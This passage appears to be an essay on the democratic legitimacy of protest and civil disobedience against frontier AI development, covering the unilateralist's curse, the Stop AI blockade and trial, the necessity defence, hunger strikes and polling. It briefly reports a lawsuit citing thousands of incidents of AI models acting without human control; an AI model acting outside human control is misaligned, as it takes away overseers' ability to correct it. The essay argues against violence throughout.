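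In the case of AI, it is hard to decide who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who could have acquired that ability but decided it was too dangerous. A vote among the heads of frontier AI firms would have this bias, since a scientist who refused to found such a firm would have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the act would affect, which would bring their remedy much closer to democracy.

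### Where the curse does not apply

The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all ten have read the same essays and make the same mistakes, the chance that someone acts wrongly is closer to 10%, but a vote then offers little protection. The unilateralist's curse is also milder when others can undo the act. It does not arise if only one person could act, or if the others held back for reasons unrelated to the act's merits. If an engineer's nine colleagues keep quiet because they fear for their shares, their silence is not evidence that they think speaking up would be wrong.

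Whistleblowing is a problem for the principle of conformity. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of the officials with access to them presumably opposed a leak, so he would have stayed silent if he had deferred to an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the imagined voters could include the public, many of whom might have supported him. This is reasonable, but the person who wants to act still has to imagine who would vote and how.

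*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has usually helped. It relies on Bostrom and colleagues' concession that it is far from clear that conformity would have improved history. But they also say that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past mavericks faced strong pressure to conform, which the curse partly offset. That pressure is weak in today's AI industry, which rewards being first. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people who already allow for the curse when they estimate an act's value are much less exposed to it. Few people are likely to do this well under pressure.

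### When the legislature has decided nothing

Waldron and Christiano explain why people should comply with a democratic decision. But Congress has passed no law on catastrophic AI risk, so a critic can reply that there is no decision to comply with. The critic is partly right. Congress's inaction is not an order to leave AI alone, so a campaigner who demands a pause is not defying Congress. Whether that inaction reflects what the public wants is a separate question.

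A government's silence does not give anyone else the right to decide, however. If flatmates have not agreed on what to do with their shared savings, none of them may spend the money. The political theorist Anna Stilz makes a similar point about people who live without a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that individuals who lay down rules for others, however conscientiously, subject them to a private will. Her remedy is a shared legal system that comes from everyone and applies to everyone. By that reasoning, people who notice that the law is missing should work to create it.

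The flatmates' savings stay in the bank while they argue, but AI firms keep training models while Congress does nothing, so its inaction favours the firms. The reply is therefore more useful against developers than for them. They cannot claim that the public has accepted the risk, because no legislature representing the whole country has ever said so.

### People without a vote

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, yet Congress has more influence over frontier AI than any other legislature. Daily Maverick reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told a summit in Delhi in February 2026 that a few countries or a few billionaires cannot be left to decide AI's future. *The Right to AI* (2025) bases a right to take part in decisions about AI on the democratic principle that people affected by public decisions should have some input. Taken literally, that principle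 would give a farmer in Bangladesh a say in American AI law.

Christiano agrees that foreigners should have some say in what happens in the United States. He thinks they can have it for now through their governments' negotiations with the American government, provided that their governments really represent them and neither side takes unfair advantage. The first condition fails for people living under dictatorships, and the second is doubtful when one country controls most of the technology. Foreign policy may also give citizens a reason to disobey that competes with their reasons to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an unjust war, in which the duty not to harm foreigners may outweigh the duty to treat fellow citizens as equals. The same could be true when a country exposes foreigners to a grave AI risk.

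Future people are harder to include because they cannot vote, negotiate or complain. A country can appoint someone to speak for them, as Wales has done with its Future Generations Commissioner, but the commissioner answers to people alive today. Future people also have reasons to want both caution and progress on AI, since they need humanity to survive and would benefit from any cures that AI helps to find.

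These gaps show that Congress lacks full authority over a worldwide risk, but they do not give that authority to an executive in San Francisco or a saboteur, whom Bangladeshis and future people did not choose either. They support agreement between governments. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, the computer scientist David Krueger wants governments, above all those of the United States and China, to enforce international limits on AI. Obsolete reported that Amodei told CBS he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, but expected it to take years. That arrangement would still leave out the Chinese public.

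### A catastrophe that would end democracy

People who lose a vote can usually try again at the next election, which makes losing easier to accept, but there would be no next election after human extinction. A critic can therefore argue that a democracy has no more authority to permit extinction than to abolish voting, and that people who prevent extinction are protecting democracy. Time may also be short. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

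This is the most persuasive of the three replies, but people on opposite sides can use it. An AI executive can argue that democracy will end if China builds the most powerful AI first, so he must race without waiting for permission. In June Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, a wise but very slow creature in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two Hobbits try to rouse before an army cuts down his forest. The Hobbits respond to his slowness by trying to persuade him, not by taking charge of the forest themselves.

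The passengers on United Flight 93 are a better model for an emergency. On September 11, 2001, they learned by phone that hijackers had flown other planes into buildings, and they attacked the hijackers on their own. They voted first, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity’s Flight 93 Moment* (2026). The passengers had very good evidence, almost no time and nobody in authority to turn to. People who fear AI have more time and weaker evidence, and most of the people their actions would affect have no part in the decision. The essay concludes that voters and their representatives should take control from the AI companies.

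Under this reply, private people may take some emergency steps, provided the danger is clear and close and no public body can act in time. An outsider's step, like a firm's own decision, is easier to justify if it keeps the matter open than if it settles it for good. Forcing a month's delay in a model's release, for example, would keep the matter open.

### What citizens may and must do

When a legislature has not acted on AI risk, citizens may still publish evidence, organise boycotts, refuse to work on frontier models and campaign against legislators who ignore the subject. They may also sue a developer that breaks existing law. Waldron objects to courts overruling legislation, but he accepts that they may make officials follow it.

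Local government gives citizens another lawful route. The largest models need data centres, which need land, permits and electricity. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) describes this as democratic leverage and calls for a moratorium on new facilities for training the largest models. A county that refuses a permit is making a democratic decision about its own land. But it can do little about the global risk alone, because a developer needs only one willing county and the United States has more than 3,000. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, and only a state or national rule would fix it.

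On this view, citizens' duties go beyond pressing for a law. They should be honest about how uncertain the danger is, because exaggerating it to win votes denies others the chance to judge for themselves. They should also keep listening to opponents. Waldron notes that when the House of Commons debated abortion in 1966, even members on the losing side praised how respectfully the others had listened to them. If Congress passes a weaker AI law than a citizen wanted, she should normally comply with it, but she may immediately campaign to strengthen it.

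## The view that protesters may break the law

Voting, lobbying and suing are slow, and some people who fear AI think they may break the law in the meantime. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, California, broke it openly and went to jail in August 2026. She was probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI, according to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. She admits doing it, so the dispute is over whether she was justified.

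### The blockade and the trial

On February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent global ban on superintelligence, chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they were on private property and could keep protesting on the public sidewalk a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group’s Criminal Trial* reported that the offices were closed that day, a Saturday.

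In June 2026 a jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The last offence also covers staying at an unlawful assembly after a warning. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, which credits reduced to seven, starting on August 14. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service.

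Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, testified for the defence. Stop AI had hoped that a jury would, for the first time, consider whether AI threatens humanity with extinction. That spring Russell also testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where the judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). In Kaufmyn's trial, those risks mattered legally mainly for the necessity defence, the argument that she broke the law to prevent a greater harm.

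The public accounts do not make clear whether Begert instructed the jury on necessity. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that when the trial began, Mishaan planned to argue necessity but the judge had not yet allowed it. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* says that the jury rejected Kaufmyn's argument that her actions were necessary. The prosecutors' announcement of the verdict does not mention necessity. Jurors can hear a defendant's reasons without being told that they may acquit on that ground. In 2016, a judge in Washington State let experts testify for five climate activists who had blocked an oil train, then told the jury not to consider necessity. Kaufmyn's conviction therefore does not show that the jury weighed the danger of AI and found it too small to justify her actions.

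### Rawls's conditions

John Rawls gave the standard philosophical account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His account applies to a nearly just democracy, whose citizens should normally obey even laws they think unjust. In his view, civil disobedience is an appeal to the majority's sense of justice. Protesters may make that appeal if the injustice is substantial and clear and lawful appeals have failed, unless so many groups with equally good complaints are doing the same that respect for the law breaks down. They should act publicly and without violence, and accept the penalty to show that they respect the legal system even while breaking one of its rules.

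Kaufmyn protested in the way Rawls required. Her group announced the blockade through a bullhorn with reporters present, and she said before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences. Her plea of not guilty is consistent with that, since a defendant can argue her case to a jury and still accept the sentence if convicted.

It is harder to say that the injustice was clear. Rawls thought protesters should mostly object to violations of basic liberties, such as laws that stop a minority from voting, because everyone can see what is wrong with them. He was more doubtful about protests against economic injustice, which takes a lot of information to judge. The danger of AI is even harder to judge, and a majority that shared all of Kaufmyn's principles could still reject her estimate of it. She could answer that Sam Altman has called the worst case "lights out for all of us." That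 is a good reason to demand an explanation from him, but it does not make the size of the risk clear to the public.

Lawful appeals had not clearly failed either. Stop AI's founders started the group in 2024 and were blocking OpenAI's doors by that October. Other campaigners had been trying for longer and had suffered a defeat a month earlier, when California's governor vetoed SB 1047. But seven months after the February blockade, the same governor signed SB 53. As late as August 2026, Connor Leahy, who briefs legislators for the campaign group ControlAI, told Democracy Now! that most people he talks to in Congress had not heard about these issues, which suggests that many legislators had yet to be lobbied. Rawls would probably have said that Kaufmyn broke the law too soon.

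### Raz on rights and good causes

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought people have no general obligation to obey the law, but in *The Authority of Law* (1979) he denied that citizens of a liberal state have a right to civil disobedience. A right protects people even when they use it badly, as free speech protects foolish opinions. If Kaufmyn had a right to chain a door for her cause, so would a man who chains an AI regulator's door because he thinks its delays are killing cancer patients. A liberal state already gives both of them lawful ways to take part in politics, and Kaufmyn could have protested lawfully on the sidewalk a few feet away.

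Raz still thought that breaking the law could be justified, and occasionally required, if the protester's cause was right and the act did more good than harm. So however sincere Kaufmyn is, his verdict on her would depend on how dangerous OpenAI's work is and whether blocking its door makes anyone safer.

Raz's distinction also helps assess a complaint about Kaufmyn's punishment. Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, condemned the imprisonment on behalf of a human rights group and urged the authorities not to punish peaceful activists disproportionately. A week in jail may reasonably seem too much for a chain that officers cut off the same day. But if Kaufmyn had no right to block the door, the state did not wrong her simply by convicting her.

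### Forcing an issue onto the agenda

Other philosophers judge disobedience by what it does for democracy. In "Democratic Disobedience" (2005), Daniel Markovits argued that a democratic decision has authority because citizens have engaged with one another about it. Every democracy neglects some issues because parties, interest groups and legislators' habits keep them off the agenda. In his view, protesters may break the law to make the public take up a neglected issue, and they don't have to claim to know the right answer.

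This argument suits the blockade much better than Rawls's does. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety. On February 11 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Leahy's remark about Congress weakens Kaufmyn's case under Rawls's conditions but strengthens it here, because legislators who have not heard of an issue cannot have considered it.

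But Markovits's argument limits what protesters may do. They may cause only the disruption needed to reopen the question, and they must stop once the public has reconsidered it, even if they lose. So Stop AI may use disobedience to get people to discuss a permanent ban, but it may not block doors until it gets one. The argument is also weaker for a blockade in December 2026 than for one in February 2025, because Congress has spent months arguing over AI bills.

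Protesters' choice of target also matters, because they aim to change what the public and its representatives discuss. Khan reports that more than 30 student activists occupied a Washington building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office and that police arrested 13 of them. Companies keep issues off the agenda partly by lobbying, so the office was a more political target than the headquarters. After her sentencing, Kaufmyn said Stop AI was turning from the companies to San Francisco's City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies."

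William Smith makes a related argument in *Civil Disobedience and Deliberative Democracy* (2013). He thinks public debate can get stuck when the usual way of talking about a subject crowds out objections, and that disobedience can get the debate moving again. AI risk only partly fits this description. Newspapers have reported warnings of extinction since 2023, when the heads of the main AI firms signed one. If the public has heard those warnings and was not persuaded, protesters can make little use of Smith's argument, which is meant for views that cannot get a hearing.

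Since Smith wants better debate, a protest should also leave its audience better informed. Russell's testimony could do that. Kaufmyn's statement from jail was less useful, because she said the heads of technology companies "don't care about us" and expect to become immortal by uploading themselves. Several of those executives have publicly asked for AI laws, and a listener who knows this may discount the rest of her statement.

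### Whether anyone has a duty to break the law

Guido Reichstadter, who put the chain on the door, told reporters that everyone who understands the threat has a responsibility "to take direct nonviolent action immediately," according to KQED. He is claiming a duty to act, which is a stronger claim than that a blockade is permissible.

Candice Delmas makes the best-known case for such duties in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). She shows that the usual arguments for obeying the law sometimes require people to break it. One of those arguments is that everyone must help rescue others from grave danger when the burden is reasonable, and that people do this by supporting a state that keeps everyone safe. Delmas replies that if the law itself leaves people in danger, the same duty can require disobedience, such as illegally sheltering a refugee.

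If OpenAI's work really endangered 8 billion people, a week in jail would be a small sacrifice for stopping it. But an act is a rescue only if it helps someone. Shutting OpenAI's front door on Saturday, February 22, made nobody noticeably safer that evening, unlike giving a refugee a place to hide. Delmas also recognises many ways to resist injustice, including learning about it and speaking out. An engineer who would lose her visa if arrested has a good reason to choose one of those. Delmas's argument therefore supports a duty to do something about AI risk more than it supports Reichstadter's claim that everyone must take direct action.

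### The necessity defence in California

Courts ask narrower questions than philosophers do. California's standard jury instruction on necessity requires a defendant to show that each of these things is more likely true than not:

- She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
- She had no adequate legal alternative.
- Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
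- She believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed so too.
- She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard easily meets all of these requirements. Kaufmyn plainly believed what she said and did nothing to create the danger. A chained door can be dangerous in a fire, but that risk is tiny compared with human extinction. She would struggle to show that there was an emergency and that she had no legal alternatives. A court would also consider both points when deciding what a reasonable person would have believed.

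In November 2025 she told reporters that there was a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years." A blizzard forecast for next winter would not justify the hiker in breaking into the cabin, because the hiker would have time to ask the owner, rent a room or stay at home. Courts require the harm to be imminent because a distant harm usually leaves time for lawful solutions.

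Kaufmyn's defenders can reply that the last chance to prevent a harm may come long before the harm itself. People on a raft drifting towards a waterfall have to start paddling while the water is still calm. This is a fair criticism of a rule based only on the date of the disaster. But the argument requires evidence that the last chance is close, and little suggested that it was in February 2025. A later protester could also cite the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, though a court would still ask why blocking a door was the only remedy.

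Lawful alternatives were easier to find. Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (2026) reports that four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in November 2026 to freeze frontier AI development. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July attack and cites thousands of reported incidents in which AI models acted without human control. Nobody could have filed quite that case in February 2025. The suit may fail, and Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers have doubted whether anyone can sue to stop an AI catastrophe in advance. Still, an alternative can be adequate without being certain to work, so the next protester who chains an AI firm's door will have to explain why she could not wait for a ruling.

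Animal-rights activists have also tried the necessity defence. One trial judge refused it because it does not cover harm to animals (Nonhuman Rights Project, *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10*, 2025). That reason would not apply to Kaufmyn, who wanted to protect people.

Another of these cases may matter more for AI protesters. A California appeals court rejected an activist's necessity defence, but held that he should have been allowed to argue that he honestly believed he had that defence. That argument helps only with crimes that require a specific intent, such as trespass with intent to interfere with a business, one of the offences of which the jury convicted Kaufmyn. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* explains that the activist had opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that his plan was lawful. Reichstadter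 claimed a "right of necessity" as he chained the door, but a court would want better evidence of good faith than that claim.

### Direct and indirect protest

Federal courts in California are stricter. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, and splashed simulated blood around it to object to American involvement in El Salvador. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, which is breaking a law that is not the target of the protest. The judges reasoned that a policy Congress lawfully adopted is not a harm that a court can weigh against a crime. They added that such a protest cannot stop the harm by itself, because other people must respond to it, and that a lawful alternative always exists, because Congress can change the policy.

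Kaufmyn did not object to the law of trespass, so her protest was also indirect. *Schoon* did not bind the state court that tried her, and part of its reasoning fits her case badly, because Congress had not adopted a policy on catastrophic AI risk that she was asking a jury to overrule. Its point about causes does apply very well, since locking the front door of a closed office does not stop a model from training in a data centre elsewhere. The blockade could reduce the danger only by persuading someone with more power to act.

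Anyone who relies on both the philosophical case for disobedience and the necessity defence faces a dilemma. Rawls, Markovits and Smith defend disobedience as a way to persuade the public, which leaves the decision to others. The necessity defence requires an act that prevents the harm itself. The more a blockade works by persuading people, the harder it is to call necessary. If it shut a company down, it would look less like persuasion and more like a few people deciding for everyone, which defenders of democratic authority object to.

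*Schoon*'s claim that a lawful alternative always exists is too strong. Congress can always change its mind in theory, but it may not do so in time. If a court counts the chance to write another letter to a senator as a lawful alternative, nobody in a democracy could ever meet the condition that no alternative exists, however close the disaster.

### What happened in the climate cases

Climate activists have tried the necessity defence more often than AI activists, and with much better-established science. They have still seldom won with it:

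| Protest | What the court did with the defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Painting a chimney at Kingsnorth coal power station, England, 2007 | Let the jury consider a similar defence, "lawful excuse" for damaging property to protect other property | Jury acquitted all six in 2008 |
| Blocking an oil train in Everett, Washington, 2014 | Let experts testify, then told the jury not to consider necessity | Jury convicted the five of trespass but acquitted them of obstructing a train |
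| Closing a pipeline valve in Montana, 2016 | Barred it | Jury convicted the activist |
| Closing pipeline valves in Minnesota, 2016 | Allowed it before trial | Judge acquitted the activists for lack of evidence of damage, before they could present it |
| Blocking work on a gas pipeline in Boston, 2016 | Heard it after prosecutors had reduced the charges to civil infractions | Judge found the protesters not responsible |

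The most important American decision is *State v. Ward* (2019). In October 2016 Ken Ward closed a valve on a pipeline in Washington State carrying oil from Canada's tar sands. The trial judge barred the necessity defence. The first jury could not agree, and a second convicted Ward of burglary. An appeals court overturned the conviction because Ward had offered enough evidence for a jury to consider the defence. He had worked on environmental problems for decades and wanted to show that lawful efforts had failed and that direct action had sometimes succeeded.

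Ward won the chance to make his argument, not a ruling that it was right. Washington's test also helped him, because it requires a defendant to show that there was no reasonable legal alternative but does not list imminence as a separate condition. An activist doing the same thing in a state that requires an emergency would have a harder case.

In many of these cases, the judge's decision about what the jury may hear matters more than the jurors' views on climate change. According to the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, a defendant in federal court may put necessity to a jury only if her evidence, read as favourably as possible, would establish every element of the defence. If it falls short on imminence or legal alternatives, the jury cannot consider the defence, however great the danger. In the oil train case, the judge thought the activists had shown every element except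 the lack of reasonable legal alternatives.

Kaufmyn's position was weaker than Ward's in several respects. Ward could cite his group's long record of failed lawful efforts, and he temporarily stopped some oil from flowing. Kaufmyn could describe a larger and perhaps sooner catastrophe, but there was much less agreement among experts that it was coming.

### Hunger strikes

A protester can draw attention to AI risk through great personal sacrifice without breaking the law. On September 2, 2025, Reichstadter delivered a letter to Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and began a hunger strike. He asked Dario Amodei to stop developing advanced AI or to meet him and explain "why he feels he has the right to put our society in danger," according to California Insider's *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*. Amodei did not reply, and Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days because, he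 said, his body was beginning to shut down. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that he had also held a two-week hunger strike over climate change in Miami in 2022.

Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, to promise to stop developing frontier models if the other major developers did the same. The firms discussed similar conditional promises a year later. Dazed reported that several researchers stopped to talk to the strikers, while many others kept their eyes on the floor. One striker said that if Hassabis thinks everyone might die, his actions should match. In Rawls's terms, this was a good appeal because it relied on something Hassabis already believed.

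Hunger strikes avoid most objections to the blockade. The striker doesn't take anyone's property or stop anyone from going to work, and he leaves the decision about AI to others. But hunger strikes still raise a moral problem, because a person who says "meet my demand or I will die" applies pressure that has nothing to do with the quality of his argument. Gandhi thought a fast should reform people who already cared about the person fasting, not extort concessions from opponents. Reichstadter's request for a meeting was closer to an appeal than to extortion, since Amodei could easily grant it and Reichstadter ended his strike before it killed him.

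Delmas has defended a right to hunger strike for prisoners, who have few other ways to make anyone listen. A hunger striker outside an office in San Francisco has many other ways, so the case for risking his health is weaker. Nobody has a duty to starve for AI policy, and people with children have a particular reason not to. But hunger strikes weaken the claim that protesters must break the law to show how serious they are.

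### Why the defenders stop at nonviolence

Rawls argues that violence defeats the purpose of civil disobedience, because a protester cannot appeal to people's sense of justice while threatening to hurt them. Markovits and Smith oppose violence on similar grounds, because frightened people don't debate freely and an injured person loses her say altogether.

Raz's definition of civil disobedience allows for violence. He pointed out that a lawful strike by ambulance drivers could do more harm than some violent acts. But he thought violence needs a far stronger justification, because it harms people directly, encourages more violence and turns possible allies into opponents. Delmas goes furthest, as she thinks some uncivil resistance, including occasional force, can be justified against serious injustice. But she requires resisters to respect others' basic interests, including their lives and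 bodily integrity, and to choose the least harmful course available. An attack on an AI executive or engineer fails both requirements.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who supported Kaufmyn, said while urging nonviolent action that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads." Even taken literally, the comparison would not justify attacking people who work at those companies, because people may use force against a gunman only when he is about to shoot, when force would stop him, and when nothing milder would. An engineer at her desk is not about to kill anyone. If she were hurt, her colleagues and rival firms would continue the work. Milder options also remain, including all the lawful ones that legislators and courts are now considering. Courts also limit the defence of necessity regardless of how many lives breaking the law might save. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), English judges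 convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy to eat him, although they might otherwise have starved.

Some people think the size of the stakes changes this. On the assumptions used earlier for a citizen who campaigns for an AI law, a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing the deaths of 8 billion people is worth 0.8 lives on average. Someone might try to justify violence with the same multiplication. But the sum leaves out the chance that violence makes a catastrophe more likely, for example by discrediting people who want an AI law or by driving research into secrecy. If an attack is as likely to wreck a good law as to secure one, the expected benefit is:

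(8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000) − (8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000) = 0

The victim's injury is real, and it would still be disproportionate if the odds were slightly better, because nobody could know the odds well enough to justify hurting a person.

The unilateralist's curse is another reason for a flat rule against violence. If each of 1,000 worried people has only a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that violence is justified, at least one of them almost certainly will. A movement that leaves the decision to individual judgement should therefore expect some violence, even if nearly all its members are sensible. If members agree never to use violence, the movement does not depend on every one of them judging correctly.

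### How campaign groups have responded to threats and attacks

Stop AI had to apply its rule to one of its own founders. On November 22, 2025, the group announced that he had assaulted another member. It said the assault and his statements had made the group "fear that he might procure a weapon" to use against employees of AI companies, according to KQED. OpenAI had locked down its offices the day before over threats the authorities believed came from him. He said he no longer belonged to the group and then disappeared. He had been due to stand trial with Kaufmyn and Reichstadter.

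By making the warning public, the group put the safety of AI workers ahead of its own reputation and its loyalty to a friend. A day before the announcement, Reichstadter had told Levy that he would do "whatever it nonviolently takes" (*Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, 2025). At the start of Kaufmyn's trial, a reporter asked her about the missing man. She appealed to him through a livestream to get in touch, and said that the group could learn from its past mistakes. Other campaigns set stricter limits. PauseAI, which wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, tells its volunteers to keep their protests lawful.

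On April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he had written about existential risk from AI, and officers reportedly found a manifesto that named other AI executives. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) reported that some people online blamed "AI doomers," meaning people who believe AI threatens human existence.

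That charge is too broad. Altman and Amodei have also said that AI could kill everyone, and nobody sensible blames them for the attack. People who warn of a danger are not to blame when a stranger uses the warning as an excuse. But a group that tells its followers they may have only one to three years to live can expect some of them to be desperate. It should tell them just as plainly that hurting people is wrong and would not make anyone safer, and it should report anyone who seems likely to try.

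## Whether the missing laws reflect a public choice

Wynd Kaufmyn would have had a much weaker case for blocking OpenAI's door if Congress had studied the danger, debated a ban and voted it down, because she would have been trying to overturn a decision by her fellow citizens' representatives. Congress has never voted on a ban, but people who want to act in its place still need to know why it has done so little, because the objection from democracy is stronger under some explanations than others.

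In 1987, a Supreme Court majority took Congress's failure to overturn an earlier ruling as a sign that Congress approved of it. Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that Congress might instead have been unable to agree on a change, unaware of the ruling, indifferent to it, or guilty of "political cowardice".

### Four readings of legislative silence

Suppose a residents' committee never answers a tenant's letter asking for a fire escape. The committee may have discussed the request and decided against it. Its members may all want a fire escape but disagree about the design. They may not have opened the letter, or the landlord may have paid the chairman to lose it. Congress's failure to pass a law on catastrophic AI risk has the same four readings:

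| Reading | What happened | Evidence to look for | Best lawful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered decision | Legislators weighed the proposals and chose to have no law | A vote on the merits, and reasons that legislators defend to voters | Change the public's mind |
| Deadlock | Most legislators wanted some law but could not agree on one, or could not get it past the people able to block it | Rival bills with real support that die without a vote | Press for a compromise, and press whoever is blocking it |
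| Neglect | Legislators never paid the subject enough attention to form a view | Few hearings, and members who don't know what a bill contains | Inform legislators |
| Capture | People with money at stake stopped a law that would otherwise have passed | Legislators who change position after receiving money or threats | Expose the money, and vote out those who took it |

Under the first reading, private people who forcibly impose their own limits on AI developers are overriding the legislature, but a firm that only slows its own work is not. Under the other three readings, the legislature has made no decision that anyone could override. This weakens the democratic objection, but the lack of a decision doesn't give anyone the right to decide for everyone else.

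### What Americans say they want

Polls can test the claim that Congress held back because the public did not want a law, but they cannot show why Congress has not passed one, since representatives may in good faith reject something that most of their voters want.

The missing laws do not appear to reflect a public choice. A September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows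 development, and 9% opposed it.

The exact figures depend on how the question is worded. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and notes that many people choose a middle answer if pollsters offer one, as 37% did in a recent Pew Research Center survey. But in all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one.

Wording matters even more in polls about extinction. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can be very concerned about a danger they consider unlikely, as many parents are about kidnapping, so this doesn't mean that 73% expect a catastrophe. When another poll asked how large the risk of human extinction from AI was, 33% called it high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for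 society, oppose more data centers*. In a Politico poll described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 37% thought that AI posed a significant risk of destroying humanity or would almost certainly do so. Roughly a third of Americans therefore seem to think the risk is large, and many more are concerned about it.

These polls are weak evidence of how much people care. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote. AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues, just behind gun policy and far behind the economy, which 84% called very important. According to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, about four in ten voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with eight in ten for lowering the cost of living. Legislators who ignored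 AI before 2026 had little reason to expect voters to punish them for it.

The polls are also weak evidence of what people would give up. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development, but that isn't a sacrifice for the majority who already want AI to slow down. The pollsters might have got a different answer by asking about lower pensions or a later cancer drug. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said that developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported. But people do seem to mind falling behind China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in the same week that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China does. Many people apparently want both safety and a lead over China, and legislators may not be able to write a bill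 that provides both.

People who want slower AI also don't always trust Congress to slow it. In another Pew survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI, according to University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. Some of them may prefer no law to a bad one. Still, few Americans seem content with no rules, so if Congress chose to have none, it was not following public opinion.

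### The votes that Congress has taken

In July 2025, the Senate came the closest it has to voting on whether AI should go unregulated. The House had voted 215 to 214 for a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied a softer version to broadband funding and then negotiated a five-year compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn later abandoned the compromise and moved to strike the provision, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

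Senators had a chance to vote for the country to have no AI rules, and almost all of them voted against it. But the margin exaggerates their agreement. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision once it was certain to lose. Blackburn's main concerns were children's safety online and musicians whose voices AI can copy, not catastrophe. The vote kept states free to regulate AI, but it does not show that senators wanted a federal law.

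The House vote is better evidence of neglect. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill but said afterwards that she had not known it contained the provision and would have voted no if she had. Her side won by one vote, so the bill might have failed in the House if she had read the provision.

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and dropped the idea when too many members objected. Congress has therefore refused more than once to remove existing AI rules, but has passed none of its own on catastrophic risk.

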